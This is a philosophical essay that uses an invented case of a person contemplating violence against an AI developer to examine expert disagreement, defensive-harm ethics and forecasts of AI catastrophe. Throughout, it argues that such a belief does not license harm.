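# Expert Disagreement and Permission to Harm: Acting on a Contested Belief in AI Catastrophe

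## The case of a confident believer whom experts contradict

People who study artificial intelligence disagree widely about how likely advanced AI systems are to cause a catastrophe. Two branches of philosophy bear on how someone should act amid such disagreement. The epistemology of disagreement concerns what a person should believe after learning that others who are at least as competent have reached a different answer. The ethics of defensive harm concerns when one person may injure or kill another to stop a threat. Both apply to someone who believes that a great danger is coming, knows that qualified people reject this, and thinks her belief entitles her to hurt somebody. Their disagreement is clearly relevant to whether she is right, but it is much less clear whether it also affects what she may do, even if she can rationally keep her belief.

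The question has some practical urgency. In April 2026 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who thinks the danger is very high, published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay that distinguishes the call for binding law from violence by individuals. An invented case is better for examining the reasoning because we can specify its details.

Mara follows AI research closely and has studied the arguments about its dangers. She puts the chance that AI causes a catastrophe at 0.6. Her peers, who have read the same work and whose judgement on such questions is about as good as hers, put it at 0.02. She has discussed it with them and has not changed her mind. She is considering an act that would seriously injure someone she thinks is helping to cause the danger, and she would describe it as defending everyone else.

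### Belief among people who disagree

Mara's 0.6 is a credence, a degree of confidence in a claim on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks a fair coin is as likely to land heads as tails has a credence of 0.5 in heads. Since Mara's credence in catastrophe is 0.6, she herself thinks there is a 0.4 chance that none will come.

An epistemic peer is someone about as well informed as oneself on a question and about as likely to be right. The standard example comes from Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). Two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, as they have often done before with equal success, and one gets $43 a share while the other gets $45. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) lists evidence, background knowledge, time spent, bias and attentiveness among the relevant factors. Peers need not match on every factor, because an advantage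 in one can make up for a weakness in another.

The same entry describes a stricter kind of peer, someone to whom one would have given even odds of being right in the event of a disagreement. A friend may seem generally as reliable as oneself about the climate and still not be a peer in this sense, because one is sure that if the friend turned out to deny global warming, the friend would be wrong. Mara accepts that her colleagues are peers in the ordinary sense. If she also had to accept that they are peers in the stricter sense, she could hardly hold on to 0.6, so whether she must accept this is one of the points on which the two main views of disagreement differ.

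Conciliationism is the view that disagreement with peers requires one to move substantially towards their opinion. If Mara averaged her own 0.6 with a single peer's 0.02, giving them equal weight, she would come down to 0.31. Christensen thinks that the diners should end up with roughly equal credence in $43 and $45. According to the steadfast view, one may sometimes keep one's opinion unchanged after learning that peers disagree, so a diner who did the sum correctly might go on believing in $43. Many people find this hard to accept in the restaurant case but easier for questions where the evidence is richer. Mara takes herself to be a steadfast believer, a person who rationally keeps a belief that her peers reject.

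First-order evidence bears directly on the disputed claim, as the printed total bears on each diner's share. Higher-order evidence is about how well someone has judged the first-order evidence, and the friend's different sum is an example. The peers' figure of 0.02 is also higher-order evidence. Mara learns from it that people as able as she is have read the same material and reached a very different number, but she learns nothing new about AI systems.

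### When defensive harm is permissible

Bolinger (2020), in *The Moral Grounds of Reasonably Mistaken Self-Defense*, describes the common view that one may harm someone in self-defence when, and because, this is necessary to avoid unjustly suffering a similar or worse harm for which that person would be responsible. Most philosophers extend some such permission to the defence of others. The permission has several conditions, and Mara must meet all of them.

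There must be a wrongful threat, and the target must be liable to defensive harm. A person is liable if, by being responsible for a wrongful threat, they have lost the right not to suffer harm that averts it. Lazar (2017), in *Risky Killing*, follows the usual practice of calling anyone who is not liable "innocent", whatever their character. The clear cases of liability involve an attacker who is trying to murder somebody. Mara's target is not attacking anyone, and at most contributes, along with many others, to a danger that has not yet arrived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes an unsettled dispute about whether such people are liable. Several writers hold that civilians contribute too little to an unjust war to become liable to killing. A case on the other side involves 110 helpers who each pour a litre of water into a bath where a man is drowning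 his victim. A hundred litres would be enough, so no single helper makes a difference, yet it seems that the victim may kill one of them if that is the only way to escape.

If Mara's target is not liable, she might appeal instead to a lesser-evil justification, the kind that allows a bystander to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. In such cases the person harmed keeps the right not to be harmed, and the good achieved must far exceed the harm. This appeal depends on the same forecast as the claim of liability, so she would still have to address her peers' dissent, even though the size of the predicted catastrophe makes the appeal tempting.

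The harm must also be necessary. On an older understanding, a defensive act fails this test only if a less harmful act is at least as likely to work. McMahan argues in *The Limits of Self-Defense* that necessity instead requires the best trade-off between harm prevented and harm caused. In his example, a victim can either kill her two murderous attackers, with a 99 per cent chance of surviving, or stop them for certain in a way that kills a bystander. She must choose the first option. Mara must likewise compare the harmful act with everything else she could do, including argument, political work and support for legislation, even where these seem to her less certain to succeed. The harm must be proportionate as well, so nobody may use a flamethrower to prevent a slap, even if nothing else would prevent it.

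Finally, the act needs a reasonable chance of success. McMahan treats this as separate from necessity and holds that a person cannot be liable to a harm that would avert nothing. If others would carry on the target's work, injuring the target would not reduce the danger, so on McMahan's account the target is not liable to the injury, however responsible they may be. Some philosophers defend hopeless resistance as a way for a victim to assert her honour or protest against the wrong. This defence is of little use to Mara, because she justifies the act entirely as prevention.

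All of these conditions concern events that have not happened yet. In *Self-Defense*, Alexander (2011) pointed out that defence is always pre-emptive and complained that almost nobody had asked how probable the expected attack must be. More philosophers work on that question now, though the 2026 revision of the Stanford entry on self-defence still describes most of the debate as being about what is permissible given the facts.

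### Facts, evidence and belief

"Permissible given the facts" is one of three things people can mean by calling an act permissible. Derek Parfit drew the distinction, and The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not Knowing Everything That Matters* explains it with a baby's candy. An act is fact-relatively wrong if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense supposing we knew all the morally relevant facts. It is belief-relatively wrong if it would be wrong supposing our beliefs about those facts were true, and evidence-relatively wrong if it would be wrong supposing we believed what the evidence gives us decisive reason to believe, and those beliefs were true. Someone who snatches the candy for fun, unaware that it is poisoned, acts wrongly relative to his beliefs but not relative to the facts, since he saves the baby's life. Someone who sees the warning on the candy, fails to draw the obvious conclusion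 and lets the baby eat it acts wrongly relative to the evidence.

Permissibility divides in the same way. If the catastrophe really is coming and Mara's act meets every condition above, her act is fact-relatively permissible, even if every expert disagrees. Belief-relative permissibility depends on what the agent believes, so expert dissent can affect it only by changing those beliefs. Even a fanatic with no evidence can act permissibly in this sense, provided that the fanatic is sincere. Evidence-relative permissibility depends on the evidence available to the agent, whatever the facts turn out to be, and that evidence includes the considered opinion of competent people. This is also the sense that someone judging Mara's claim can apply, since nobody knows the outcome beforehand.

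So disagreement matters mainly to the evidence-relative sense, though an argument of Lazar's may also give it a role in the fact-relative sense. He compares two demolition workers who each kill a trapped man. One acted after checks had put the chance of anyone being inside at 0.01, the other after hearing a voice, when the chance was 0.8. Most philosophers would call the second worker more blameworthy. Lazar thinks the second killing is also a graver wrong in the light of all the facts, because the risk the worker knowingly took is one of those facts. If he is right, fact-relative judgements also depend on probability. But the probabilities he has in mind are the agent's own credences, so Mara's peers would affect this judgement only by changing hers.

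Even someone who acts on good evidence may wrong the person she harms. In an example from Bolinger, an extraordinarily reliable source tells a dignitary that a man named Alishan is an assassin. She tasers him when he comes up to shake her hand, but the source was wrong. Most people judge that the dignitary is blameless but has seriously wronged Alishan, who did nothing to bring this on himself. Rivera-López and Venezia (2024), in *Against the Evidence-Relative View of Liability to Defensive Harm*, accordingly argue that liability depends on the facts, but allow that permissibility may depend on the evidence in some contexts. Mara's good reasons for thinking someone liable cannot make that person liable. At most, her evidence could permit an act that may still wrong the person she injures.

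### The argument and where dissent can break it

Mara's reasoning, set out in steps, is short:

1. Mara's belief that AI will probably cause a catastrophe, to which this person is contributing, is rational.
2. If that belief is true, seriously injuring this person would be justified as defence of others.
3. So Mara may injure this person.

Step 2 is doubtful even without expert disagreement, since an act like the one Mara considers may well be unnecessary or too unlikely to succeed. But even if we grant it for the sake of argument, the conclusion does not follow. Step 1 is about what it is rational to believe, and step 2 is about what would be justified if the belief were true. Neither covers what someone may do when she holds the belief without knowing whether it is true. To reach step 3, Mara needs a further premise, roughly that anyone who rationally believes a claim that would, if true,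 justify harm may do the harm. Step 2 assumes that the catastrophe is coming, but Mara's credence in that is only 0.6. By her own estimate, there is a 0.4 chance that she would injure someone without averting anything.

Expert dissent can break the argument in two places. First, it can lower the believer's confidence, which undoes step 1. McMahan describes a similar case in *Can Soldiers Be Expected to Know Whether Their War Is Just?*. A soldier is suddenly ordered to fight in a distant country. The government bases the order on factual claims that experts among his fellow citizens deny. The soldier is not entitled to much confidence in either side's account, and McMahan thinks the presumption is then against fighting, because fighting risks intentionally killing innocent people, while refusing risks only failing to save some.

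Dissent could also remove the permission without affecting the belief. It would then be a defeater of the permission, a fact that makes an otherwise permissible act impermissible. Another of Christensen's examples makes this idea attractive, though he uses it for a different purpose. Two doctors study the same patient. One has a credence of 0.65 in a diagnosis that calls for an excruciatingly painful treatment, and the other has 0.35. Christensen grants that a 65 per cent chance of the diagnosis would justify prescribing the treatment. Yet it seems wrong for the first doctor to prescribe it while admitting that the evidence supports the colleague's figure equally well. Christensen concludes that the doctor must either fault the colleague's reasoning or revise the credence. One could also conclude that the doctor may keep the credence but may not impose that much pain because of it. Harming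 Mara's target seems even harder to justify, because the patient would suffer for his own benefit and the target would suffer for other people's.

What follows is mainly about the second route, partly because the first may not be enough. If Mara lowered her estimate to 0.31, or even to her peers' 0.02, she could restart the argument from the lower figure, because a catastrophe is so large that even a small chance of it weighs heavily. If the steadfast view is correct about her, the first route is unavailable. Nor can she wait for philosophers to settle the matter. One can suspend judgement about a claim, but, as the Stanford entry on disagreement observes, suspending judgement about whether to do something is much the same as not doing it.

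Someone who has to judge a permission like the one Mara claims can take the remaining steps in this order:

- separate the claims in dispute, since experts may reject one and accept another, and count the dissent on each;
- decide whether Mara may keep her credence at 0.6;
- decide whether a rational belief is enough to permit harm to somebody else;
- set the probability that the justification must reach, and work out the risk of doing a grave wrong;
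- allow for everyone else who could act on the same belief;
- settle whether the same limit binds AI developers, who also impose risks on others, and people who act within the law.

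## Separating the claims in dispute and counting the dissent on each

Mara and her peers disagree about one number, the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Her permission to injure someone depends on more than that number. It depends on five claims:

1. AI is likely to cause a catastrophe.
2. The person she would injure is contributing to that danger and is responsible for doing so.
3. Injuring this person would make the catastrophe less likely.
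4. Nothing less harmful would do.
5. The injury is proportionate to the good it would achieve.

Mara needs all five claims to be true, so dissent on any one of them counts against her. Someone can share her fear of AI but think hurting people would achieve nothing, or put the danger at one in fifty and still hold the people who create it responsible.

Vavova (2014) points out in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism* that two people may disagree about the death penalty only because they disagree about the empirical question of whether it deters crime. The dispute over Mara's act also mixes empirical and moral questions. Whether the injury would lower the risk depends on how companies, governments and the public respond to violence, and an AI researcher has no special knowledge of that. Whether the injury is proportionate is largely a moral question.

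The proportion of dissenters matters too. Vavova thinks that if half of a hundred peers believe a claim and half deny it, this should push one towards suspending judgement, but that if seventy share one's view, more confidence may be rational. Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *The epistemology of moral disagreement*, counts opinion as substantially divided when the split is no more uneven than about 60 to 40. Suppose nearly everyone at a large dinner table works out that each person owes $35, but one friend gets $40. The friend has probably made the mistake. So for each of the five claims, we should ask whether Mara belongs to a divided group or, like that friend, disagrees with nearly everyone.

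### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the institute repeatedly asks AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions) for forecasts. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 it asked them how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of humanity dies within five years. If AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and remains a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08 per cent by 2030, 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100. If progress is rapid, and AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, the figures are 1, 5 and 10 per cent.

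Mara's peers, at 0.02, therefore match the median expert's forecast assuming slow progress, while Mara is far above the median even for rapid progress. But this depends on what she means by a catastrophe. The same panel also forecast a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert put that at 62 per cent and the median superforecaster at 70 per cent. If Mara meant this event, her 0.6 would be the ordinary expert view, but her belief would do much less to justify her act, since her case relies on the enormous size of the harm she expects. I will assume she means something at least as bad as the larger event.

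Experts may still differ widely around a median. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a working paper on earlier rounds, attributes about half of the variation in expert forecasts across all questions to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. Some of the disagreement about catastrophe is probably disagreement about how fast AI will progress. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23 per cent chance and slow progress 28 per cent, although a critic argues that this misreports what the question asked. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether a catastrophe would reach the 10 per cent threshold. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

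Other experts have given figures that look much more alarming. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents a Delphi study from late 2025, in which 272 international experts answered in several rounds and could revise their answers after seeing the group's. According to *New paper*, a forum post announcing the results, they judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had a more than 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if business continued as usual. But an outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or had intangible effects on the scale of a civilisation. A $100 billion loss is far less severe than the death of a tenth of humanity, so these experts need not disagree with the LEAP panel.

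Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran the best-known survey of AI researchers in October 2023, and reported it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. One question asked how likely it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Among the 1,321 who answered this version of the question, the median was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high figures. AI Impacts, the organisation that ran the survey, says in its *FAQ* that it assigned questions at random, so worried respondents were no more likely to be asked this one. In October 2025, AI Impacts still described the results of its 2024 survey as forthcoming.

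The people one happens to talk to can give a very different impression. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a similar question beforehand, the mean answer was 50.5 per cent, so Mara would have seemed moderate there. Informed groups can also disagree widely. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an earlier project with 22 forecasters and experts, in which the concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent.

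Some prominent people are at least as worried as Mara. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01 per cent, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, with the caveat that people define the event differently. Yudkowsky's figure is above 95 per cent, and the list gives 46 per cent for Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. In September 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The same week, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026) reported that estimate for the next decade. In November, according to Forbes Australia, Christiano said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there is "a high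 risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

Christiano did not say what probability he meant by "high", and a takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity, so we cannot place his statement directly on the LEAP scale. It does show that some qualified people disagree with Mara's peers. Expert estimates of the danger span nearly the whole range from 0 to 1, but most are well below 0.6. Many experts would agree with her that the risk is serious, but far fewer would agree that a catastrophe is more likely than not.

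### Responsibility, violence and the alternatives

There is much less evidence about what experts think of the other four claims. The closest evidence on responsibility comes from the Delphi study, whose participants judged that developers of general-purpose AI and "governance actors" are the most responsible for reducing the risks. But this is a judgement about who ought to reduce the risks, whereas liability to defensive harm requires responsibility for a wrongful threat. A regulator can have a duty to do more about AI without losing the right not to be injured. Someone could therefore accept all the panel's conclusions about responsibility and still deny that Mara's target is liable.

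Opinion seems far more one-sided on whether injuring people would lower the risk, and even people who put the risk higher than Mara does reject the idea that it would. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky argues that unlawful violence could not prevent extinction, because other people and companies would carry on the work. He compares it to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which would not help however certain the diagnosis. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that violence would increase the danger, partly by discrediting those who warn of it and ending cooperation between governments. The argument is meant even for someone who already puts the chance of extinction at 98 per cent, since 99 per cent would be worse. Both essays are mainly about whether violence would work, though Yudkowsky also takes for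 granted that it is morally bad.

These opinions matter because Mara cannot dismiss them as complacency. If a sceptic about AI risk says that her act would be pointless, she can reply that the sceptic has not understood the danger, but she cannot say this to Yudkowsky. People who disagree about almost everything else in the debate over AI reject the claim that private violence would help.

It is uncertain how lopsided opinion is. Yudkowsky writes that almost everyone who accepts a fair chance of disaster understands the point, but this is his impression, not a survey result. A commenter on the LessWrong essay observes that supporters of terrorism are unlikely to come forward and correct it. The essay's writer also admits leaving out the best case for the other side, for fear that readers would take it out of context. Public statements therefore probably make opinion look more unanimous than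 it is. Even so, Mara would need some evidence to claim that a substantial share of her peers agree with her about violence.

Many people who know the industry well are trying lawful alternatives, which bears on whether something less harmful would work. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warn that AI development could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to control the resulting systems, and ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing development deliberately. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The median expert and the median superforecaster on the LEAP panel both give a 50 per cent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the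 European Union will restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030.

Lawful action may still not be enough. A restriction on one model's release might do little to prevent a catastrophe, and Mara may think that 2030 is too late. But she has to show that injuring someone is better than joining these efforts, and hardly any of the people involved in them seem to think it is.

Proportionality depends partly on how much the injury would reduce the risk, so anyone who thinks it would not reduce the risk at all will also think it disproportionate. The remaining question is how much harm to one person a given reduction in risk can justify. Knowing how AI systems work does not qualify anyone to answer that, so neither Mara nor her peers can settle it by citing how worried AI researchers are.

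### Whom to count as a peer

So far we have counted experts as if each had an equal claim to be heard. To decide whose dissent should trouble Mara, we need to know who her peers are. Cosker-Rowland argues that peers need only be equally likely to be right about the question at hand, even if their general abilities differ. A professional mathematician is better at mathematics than most of us but no more likely to be right about 4 × 12. In practice we usually have to estimate how likely people are to be right from their evidence and general abilities.

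So Mara may have different peers for different claims. A machine learning researcher may be a better judge than she is of how AI systems are likely to behave but know less than she does about political movements, while the reverse may be true of a historian of political violence. Letting one list of experts decide all five claims would be a mistake, whichever side the list favours.

Mara must also assess other people without relying on the belief in dispute. She may not reason that since the risk is 0.6, anyone who says 0.02 must be a poor judge. Vavova calls this requirement Independence and borrows Christensen's argument that without it, a non-expert could dismiss any number of experts merely because they disagreed. Mara can still ask whether someone has read the relevant work, or whether a salary gives them a motive to find AI safe. She has to ask the same sort of question about herself,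 because if her friendships and sense of purpose depend on the danger being real, she too has a motive to believe in it.

A group of dissenters may represent fewer independent judgements than it has members. The large dinner table is persuasive because everyone there did the sum on their own. If most of them had copied one person's answer, their agreement would be worth little more than that answer alone. Likewise, if Mara's peers all arrived at 0.02 by trusting one influential sceptic, she should not count each of them as an independent check on her reasoning. Peers who heard the sceptic's argument and then examined it themselves would be partly independent. Participants in a Delphi study also influence one another, so 272 experts provide fewer than 272 independent opinions. But Mara probably learned her own arguments from a few writers, so she should take little reassurance from the agreement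 of others who learned from the same writers.

### What a forecasting record shows

Track record is the most promising test, because we can often check it without first settling the dispute. Cosker-Rowland gives the example of weather forecasters, whom we can recognise as experts because their past predictions came true. The writer Benjamin Todd applied this kind of test to AI in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) by scoring 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

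Superforecasters, for example, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted a score of only 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of the year, but models reached 94 per cent by September. The median expert in the LEAP working paper gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. In September 2026, as Live Science reported, OpenAI published a solution to one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

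Mara could reasonably discount the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, who were mainly superforecasters, to the extent that their low estimates depend on an expectation of slow progress. In the LEAP figures, the median expert's estimate for 2100 is 2 per cent under slow progress and 10 per cent under rapid progress. If Mara's peers had assumed slow progress and now accepted that it will be rapid, a similar correction would raise their estimate from 0.02 to about 0.1, which leaves most of the gap to 0.6 unexplained.

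Forecasts of AI capabilities have some connection to forecasts of catastrophe. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey that helps to track a worldview in which automated AI research leads to a surge in capabilities, which in turn leads to a range of risks. Someone who foresaw the surge got an early step of that story right. But a catastrophe also requires that dangerous systems escape control, safeguards fail, and governments respond too late or not at all. Todd's scoring provides little evidence on these further steps, because a person can be excellent at predicting benchmark scores and have no idea how a government would react to a disaster that killed ten thousand people.

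Forecasters also get feedback on benchmarks and revenue within months, so they can learn from their mistakes. Nobody has a record of forecasting the death of a tenth of humanity from AI, because no such event has ever occurred. And 18 months of rapid progress may be weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who habitually expected faster progress would have done well on many questions for much the same reason. If accuracy about AI progress did carry over to catastrophe, Mara would also have to treat the leaders of AI companies as authorities on the danger, since their errors were small, and she is unlikely to want that.

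### Disagreement too deep for peerhood

Mara can also resist the count by arguing that her disagreement with the sceptics goes so deep that they are not her peers. The idea comes from Elga (2007), a defender of conciliationism, who holds in *Reflection and disagreement* that one should give a peer's conclusions the same weight as one's own. This seems to require suspending judgement about almost everything interesting, since intelligent friends disagree about almost all of it. Elga replies that many such friends are not peers on the question at issue. As Cosker-Rowland explains the argument, people who disagree about abortion usually also disagree about whether human beings have souls and how important rights are. Even setting aside her reasoning about abortion itself, a supporter of abortion rights thinks her opponent is wrong about many related questions, so she has reason to doubt that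 the opponent is as likely as she is to be right.

Mara could say something similar. She and a sceptic may disagree about whether advanced systems would pursue goals of their own, whether theoretical arguments are good evidence about machines nobody has built, and whether past scares about technology are a useful guide. If she thinks the sceptic is wrong about all of this, she might see no reason to treat the sceptic's estimate of 0.02 as the opinion of an equal.

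Vavova's version of the point helps Mara less. Under Independence, we can't use disputed beliefs to dismiss an opponent or to show that the opponent is reliable. In one of Vavova's examples, someone believes that the world will end tomorrow because a clairvoyant has read it in the tea leaves. We disagree with this person about both the prediction and what counts as evidence for it. Once we set all of that aside, we have hardly anything left by which to judge whether they are as reliable as we are. Vavova concludes that conciliationism requires us to revise a belief only insofar as we have good independent reason to think the other person equally likely to be right. A stricter principle would require revision whenever we lacked independent reason to think ourselves more likely to be right. Vavova rejects it because we would then have to give up all our beliefs if someone disagreed with us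 about everything.

On this view, conciliationism gives no guidance in cases of deep disagreement. This does not establish that Mara is the better judge, and Vavova says explicitly that deep disagreement does not entitle us to treat our opponents as inferiors. It gives even less support to Mara's claim when someone else has to assess it. If all that person knows is that Mara and her opponent have radically different outlooks, they have no reason to think the two equally reliable and no reason to favor Mara.

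There is also a danger of dogmatism. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* on peer disagreement objects that people too often hold on to their views by deciding that those who disagree are only apparent peers. Elga would accept part of this. He thinks it absurd to conclude that you are a better judge than an adviser just by noting where you disagree and assuming that the adviser made most of the mistakes. Mara would be doing this if she stopped counting sceptics as peers because they are sceptics, and no amount of expert dissent could then count against her. Vavova considers a related worry, that keeping one's view unchanged looks like "epistemic narcissism". The reply is that we may not ignore disagreement with someone who shares most of our outlook, which is different evidence from disagreement with someone who shares none of it.

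Mara's peers seem to be people of the former kind. Cosker-Rowland objects to Elga that the sides in many moral disputes agree broadly on other matters, which gives each side reason to respect the other's judgement. The same is true here, since Mara's peers have read the same research and accept the same scientific standards as she does, and she has found their judgement on such questions about as good as her own. She would need to identify a specific disagreement that undermines all this, and do so without appealing to her estimate of the risk.

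Even if she succeeded, the argument would apply only to people who reject her view of the danger, not to Yudkowsky and others who share it but think violence would be useless or worse. They agree with her about nearly everything she and the sceptics dispute, so by Vavova's standard their dissent is the kind she has most reason to take seriously.

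## Deciding whether the belief may stay as it is

Mara cannot easily disqualify the peers who put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.02. If rationality requires her to move substantially towards them, she must give up her estimate of 0.6, and her argument fails at its first step, before the question of harm arises. Philosophers have argued for some twenty years about conciliationism, the view that rationality does require this. Justin (2025) defends it in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, noting that one critic wrote its obituary and another declared that there was no hope for it.

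### The case for moving towards one's peers

Christensen also has a case about the future, which is closer to Mara's than that of the two diners, whose restaurant bill anyone can check with a calculator. Two meteorologists went to the same school, have studied the same data and know the same models, but applying the models takes judgement as well as arithmetic. One puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 55 per cent and the other at 45 per cent. Their past forecasts have been equally accurate. Christensen thinks it obvious that the first should become less confident of rain, unless she has some special reason to think she had an advantage this time.

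The colleague has no data that she lacks, but his opinion may still matter. One argument for this, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares people to thermometers. If two equally reliable thermometers in the same room read 72 and 75, it would be irrational to keep believing 72 merely because you are holding the thermometer that reads 72.

Justin illustrates the point with numbers, following an argument of Carey's. Two equally good copy-editors count the mistakes in an article, and one finds 76 while the other finds 70. Suppose that on 80 per cent of articles they agree and are right, on 10 per cent they agree and are wrong, and on the remaining 10 per cent they disagree, with each right half the time. Before they compare notes, each has about an 85 per cent chance of being right. Once they discover that they disagree, they know that this article belongs to the last group,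 so each one's chance falls to 50 per cent. The 85 per cent figure already allowed for the possibility of disagreement, so the drop comes from learning that they actually disagree.

Independence requires the editor who found 76 mistakes to have a reason for favouring her own count that comes from outside the dispute, for instance that her colleague was drunk or had rushed the job. Her original reasoning does not qualify, because her colleague's answer is evidence that something went wrong in it. Mara would also need an independent reason to favour her own view, but she has already accepted that her peers have read the same work and judge such questions about as well as she does.

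Elga uses a "bootstrapping" argument to show what happens without this requirement. Suppose that whenever the two editors disagree, the first is allowed to be 70 per cent confident that she is right. They compare their answers on a hundred disputed articles, and nobody tells them the correct counts. She should now expect to have been right about 70 times, so she concludes that she is a much better editor than the second, merely from comparing their answers. Elga thinks that anyone who gives their own opinion extra weight is committed to this absurd conclusion.

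David Enoch, who rejects conciliationism, accepts the consequence. He argues that we have to start from our own beliefs and faculties, and that if we could trust them only as far as an independent record supported, we would end up as sceptics about everything. Justin replies that we can trust our faculties in general and still take seriously the evidence that a mistake has actually occurred. This reply seems right. The bootstrapping worry is especially pressing for Mara, because she and her peers probably disagree about many things that nobody can check for years. If she could assume each time that her peers were probably the ones mistaken, her opinion of her own judgement would rise whenever one of them contradicted her.

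Independence has difficulties too. Justin adapts an example of Thomas Kelly's, in which a sober and normally well-informed colleague announces that the Black Death never happened. Surely we may dismiss this claim, and the natural reason is our evidence that the Black Death did happen, but Independence seems to exclude that evidence. Christensen replies that an honest error is a very unlikely explanation for such a strange claim. The colleague is probably joking or has lost a bet, and we can work this out without relying on what we know of history. Justin prefers to narrow the requirement so that it excludes only the kind of knowledge on which the two people are peers. Someone who has just read a long article about the plague could then use what she learned from it. Justin admits that the line between common and special knowledge is unclear.

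Neither repair helps Mara. An estimate of 0.02 isn't bizarre, because it is close to the median expert's estimate for this century if progress is slow. Her peers have also read everything she has read.

### What pooling does to the number

The simplest way to give opinions equal weight is to average them, which lowered Mara's probability to 0.31 with one peer. With nine such peers, the average of all ten opinions is 0.078.

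Another way is to take the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it will happen divided by the probability that it won't, so Mara's odds are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and her peer's are 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, which here is about 0.175. We convert odds back to a probability by dividing them by one plus the odds, and 0.175/1.175 is about 0.15. For ten people, we multiply all ten odds and take the tenth root, which gives odds of about 0.031 and a probability of 0.03.

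| Opinions pooled with Mara's 0.6 | Average of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| One peer at 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Nine peers at 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| One peer at 0.0002 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

The last row shows why the two rules give different results. If a peer put the probability of catastrophe at 0.0002 instead of 0.02, the plain average would hardly change, because both numbers are close to zero. The geometric mean would fall from 0.15 to below 0.02, because it depends on ratios. So the highest estimate of a rare event has the most influence on a plain average. With nine peers, Mara's estimate alone contributes 0.06 of the 0.078 average.

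The geometric mean also has an advantage when new evidence arrives. Suppose Mara and one peer both learn something that doubles the odds of a catastrophe. With the geometric mean, they reach 0.26 whether they pool their opinions before or after updating on the evidence. With the plain average, they reach 0.47 if they pool first and 0.39 if they pool afterwards. That difference is hard to justify, since the opinions and the evidence are the same in both cases.

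Plain averages add up across kinds of catastrophe, an advantage that geometric means of odds generally lack. If Mara divides catastrophes into those people cause by misusing AI and those in which AI escapes control, her averages for the two kinds will add up to her average for catastrophe as a whole.

Even plain averaging can go wrong if people apply it carelessly. The Stanford entry on disagreement reports the objection that the result may depend on the order in which a person meets their peers. Suppose Mara starts at 0.6 and splits the difference with each person she meets. If she meets someone who is also at 0.6 and then someone at 0.02, she ends at 0.31. If she meets them in the opposite order, she ends at 0.455. She can avoid this by keeping count of the opinions she has already included and giving all three equal weight, which yields about 0.41 in either order.

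Justin discusses another problem, due to Jehle and Fitelson. People may be peers on some questions but not on related ones. Suppose Mara assigns probabilities of 0.2 to misuse, 0.4 to loss of control and 0.4 to no catastrophe, while someone who is her peer only on misuse assigns it 0.01. If she averages only the misuse figure, she has 0.105, 0.4 and 0.4, which do not add up to 1. She has to adjust the other two as well, and the averaging rule does not specify how.

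Conciliationism does not settle which rule to use, and Elga's own version does not mention averaging. On that version, Mara should ask what she would have thought before she studied the question, supposing that she would arrive at 0.6 and equally good judges at 0.02. Justin likewise leaves open exactly how doubts about one's reasoning should change one's credence. But under either rule in the table, a single peer brings Mara well below one half. With nine peers, she ends up at about four times their figure under one rule and one and a half times under the other.

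### Reasons for staying put

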